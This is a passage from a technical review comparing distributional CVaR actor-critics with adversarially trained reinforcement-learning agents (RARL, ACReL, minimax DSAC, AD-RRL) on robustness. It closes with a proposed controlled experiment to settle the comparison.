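| Adversary | no | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary | yes | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In tests with random actions, the risk term and training with an adversary helped about equally. In tests with an adversary, the risk term made almost no difference to a driver trained with random actions, but it nearly eliminated crashes for one trained with an adversary. This fits the idea that risk aversion helps only with dangers that occur in training.

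However, the large gain in the last row cannot be attributed to the driver's caution alone, because adding the risk term also made the adversary risk-seeking. Training a cautious driver against an ordinary adversary would have separated the two effects.

The driver is also not risk-averse when tested, because it then picks the action with the highest average over the ten heads. The learning target, as printed, does not include the variance either. The risk term therefore affects only which actions the driver tries during training, so any benefit must come from the experience it collects. The table does not report the spread between training runs, and Pan and colleagues do not describe training a new adversary against each trained driver.

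### ACReL: an adversary with a budget

ACReL, by Godbout and colleagues, turns the budgeted adversary of Chow and colleagues into a learned policy. The budget starts at 1/α. After each step, the algorithm divides the remaining budget by the factor by which the adversary multiplied the probability of the next state that occurred.

Suppose the budget is 25, and the adversary doubles the probability of a slip from 0.1 to 0.2. If the slip happens, the budget falls to 12.5. If it doesn't happen, the budget rises to 28.1, because the adversary made that outcome less likely. The expected budget is 0.2 × 12.5 + 0.8 × 28.1 = 25, and it stays at 25 whatever factors the adversary chooses.

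Both players learn with PPO, and the adversary gets two updates for each agent update so that it can keep up. Risk here means the randomness of returns. Since CVaR is the worst case over these adversaries, the risk measure and the adversary describe the same objective, and their contributions to the results cannot be separated.

The paper also contains the most direct published comparison between agents trained against a learned adversary and a distributional CVaR agent, IQN. The task is a small grid with a lava pit next to the shortest route. The agent gains 1 at the goal, loses 1 in the lava and loses 0.035 per step, and one move in ten is random. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind at α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, and compared their routes with the exact CVaR-optimal ones.

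Both methods kept further from the lava as α fell. At α = 0.04, ACReL came closer to the optimal route, while at α = 1 and α = 0.01 both were slightly too cautious. At α = 1 the adversary's budget is 1, so it cannot change anything, and the excess caution there must come from ordinary learning errors. Some runs of both methods still took poor routes after five million steps. Godbout and colleagues suspect that an agent that rarely reaches the goal by chance learns only to stay out of the lava.

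The learned adversary used most of its budget at the start, where the agent stands beside the lava. In safe areas it lowered the chance of a random move below the usual 10 per cent, which the paper interprets as a way of recovering budget. This is more a gamble than a way of saving. With a budget of 25, lowering the chance to 5 per cent doubles the budget if a random move happens, but shrinks it to 23.7 in the other 95 per cent of cases.

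The experiment shows that a budgeted adversary and a quantile critic can find similar policies when both are meant to optimise the same objective. The researchers did not test the agents with a different map or rate of random moves, so the experiment gives no evidence about performance under changed dynamics.

### Minimax distributional soft actor-critic

For continuous actions, *Improving Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Minimax Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* adds an adversary to the Gaussian DSAC of Duan and colleagues. The critic takes the state and the actions of both the driver and the adversary, and outputs the mean Q and standard deviation σ of the return. The driver maximises Q − λσ plus an entropy bonus, and the adversary minimises Q − λσ, each with its own λ. σ therefore measures the randomness of returns, although critic errors can inflate or reduce it.

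The test takes place at an intersection without traffic lights. The driver controls its acceleration along a fixed path across the intersection, and the adversary controls two cars that cross this path. The driver receives a reward of 110 for getting across, −110 for a collision and −1 at every step.

An adversary that minimises Q − λσ, the mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation, does not always choose the worst outcome. Suppose that a safe crossing returns 90, a collision returns −120, and λ = 1. A certain collision scores −120. A collision with probability 0.85 has a mean return of −88.5 and a standard deviation of 75, so it scores −163.5. The adversary would therefore let the driver escape 15 per cent of the time, and a driver maximising the same score would prefer a certain collision. A penalty on the standard deviation had the same flaw in the mass tests of Clavier and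 colleagues, and CVaR does not have it.

The paper reports that the combined agent is much more robust to changed environments than its baseline, ordinary DSAC trained among cars that move at random. The baseline has neither the risk penalty nor the adversary, so the gain may come from either or both.

Duan and colleagues later reported that the underlying algorithm, their original DSAC, is occasionally unstable and that its results depend on the scale of the rewards. One reason is that it clips target returns to within a fixed distance of the mean when it learns the variance. If that distance is 20 and one crossing in twenty ends in a collision, the standard deviation of the return is 46, but a critic with the correct mean would learn about 11. A driving policy that relies on this estimate underrates the rare crashes that the risk penalty was meant to prevent.

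### Bad episodes from a diffusion model

AD-RRL uses a diffusion model instead of a second policy. The model builds each trajectory in many small steps. At every step, a separate network predicts the return of the unfinished trajectory, and AD-RRL shifts the trajectory in the direction that lowers this prediction. The policy then trains on these trajectories with an ordinary risk-neutral actor-critic, and AD-RRL collects new experience from the simulator to improve the diffusion model.

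α sets the size of the shift. In the simplest case, with a single denoising step and a return that depends linearly on the trajectory, the shift lowers the mean return by √(2 ln(1/α)) standard deviations. At α = 0.1 this is 2.15, while CVaR at that level lies only 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. The policy therefore trains for a level of about 0.04 instead of 0.1. Foffano and colleagues aim to keep every trajectory within 1/α times its original probability, but their proof checks this limit only at the centre of each shifted distribution. In the simple case, half of the generated trajectories exceed it.

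The generated trajectories are ten steps long and start from states the robot has actually visited. The tail is therefore the tail of the ten-step return distribution. Each trajectory also gets a new budget, which makes training more pessimistic than a single budget for the whole episode would. The returns vary because of the policy's random actions, any randomness in the simulator, and the model's errors. In deterministic MuJoCo tasks, the simulator adds no randomness after the initial state, so the method partly guards against its own model's errors.

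PolyGRAD is a useful control because it has the same kind of diffusion model and policy learner as AD-RRL, but without the shift towards low returns. On Hopper, PolyGRAD scored slightly higher under standard physics, but AD-RRL's score fell less when the physics changed. That smaller drop can therefore be credited to the low-return episodes as a whole. The ablation varies the number of training steps, not the CVaR level α, so it does not show whether α matters.

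Under extreme changes, such as a very heavy cart under the pole, AD-RRL's performance declined along with that of the other methods. Foffano and colleagues suggest this is because the model generates trajectories that are hard but still plausible under the original physics. When they doubled the training steps for the model-free methods, M2TD3 overtook AD-RRL on Walker under changed physics. AD-RRL also took far more compute to train, almost four days on a cluster node with a high-end GPU, compared with half an hour on a laptop for PPO.

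### The two families side by side

The table compares CVaR actor-critics with RARL. "Measured" entries come from experiments that compared each family with its own baselines, so they do not show which family performs better. "Derived" entries follow from the definitions or from a calculation.

| | Distributional CVaR actor-critic | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| What must be random in training | Derived: the return. If physics, policy and start are all fixed, α has no effect. | Derived: nothing. The adversary supplies the disturbances. |
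| What the setting means | Derived: α is the fraction of worst predicted returns that the actor averages in each state. | Derived: the force limit is the strongest push in training. It implies no probability. |
| Cost in computation | Derived: one policy, and a critic evaluated at several quantiles. Unknown: total cost relative to RARL. | Derived: two policies. With equal turns, half of the simulated steps train the adversary. Unknown: total cost relative to CVaR. |
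| Stability | Measured: at α = 0.1, agents learned poorly on Risky Ant. | Derived: alternating updates can destabilise even linear systems. |
| Return in unperturbed conditions | Measured: above the risk-neutral agent's on some tasks, but almost no successful merges in traffic at α = 0.02. | Measured: between 1 per cent below and 8 per cent above TRPO's on five tasks. |
| Mild changes | Measured: often better than risk-neutral agents, with a best α that varies by task. | Measured: mostly better than TRPO, but worse than training with random forces on a double pendulum under weak pushes. |
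| Severe changes | Measured: mixed. The Aliengo's large lead shrank when several difficulties coincided. | Measured: mixed. A new adversary defeated the Half-Cheetah policy almost as badly as one trained without an adversary. |
| Result on a shared physics grid | Unknown | Unknown |

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test would start from one base algorithm, such as soft actor-critic with twin quantile critics, and change one thing at a time. It needs at least five kinds of agent:

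- a risk-neutral actor without an adversary
- a CVaR actor without an adversary
- a risk-neutral actor with a force adversary
- a CVaR actor with the same kind of adversary
- a risk-neutral actor with random forces up to the adversary's limit

All five agents would use the quantile critic, so that the benefits of a better critic would not be mistaken for the benefits of risk aversion. The agent trained with random forces would help show whether the adversary's skill matters or whether any disturbance would do. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the adversary's skill can make a large difference.

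The simulator would need some randomness for every agent, such as weak random pushes and an occasional motor failure, because α would have no effect without it. Every agent would get the same total number of simulated steps, counting any used to train an adversary. Hopper and Walker2d would be suitable robots because they can fall, and HalfCheetah would be suitable because a fall does not end its episodes.

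Since no formula converts a force limit into an α, the researchers would train each family at several settings and match them on unperturbed return. They could compare, for example, the CVaR and RARL agents that each keep 95 per cent of the risk-neutral return, then the pair that keep 85 per cent. They would have to choose these pairs before looking at any results from disturbed tests, unlike Clavier and colleagues, who used the mass test to choose their penalty.

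The tests would cover a grid of masses, frictions and motor strengths, both close to the training values and far from them. The researchers would also freeze each policy, train several new adversaries against it with different learning settings, and report the lowest return any of them caused. For every condition they would record the mean return, the mean return over the worst tenth of episodes, the rate of falls, and the distance covered, since a robot can stay upright by standing still.

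If an agent's return varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, about 17 runs per agent would usually be enough to detect a 10 per cent difference in return. With five runs, a common number in this literature, the difference would have to be about 20 per cent.

Such a test could refute two predictions of the theory. If motor failures become ten times as frequent, the CVaR actor should lose less performance than the RARL policy, whose adversary can push the robot but cannot switch off a motor. If the pushes become stronger than any random push in training but stay within the adversary's limit, the RARL policy should lose less. Neither method has a clear advantage in theory for a heavier body or a slippery floor, which are the changes a robot is most likely to meet outside the simulator.
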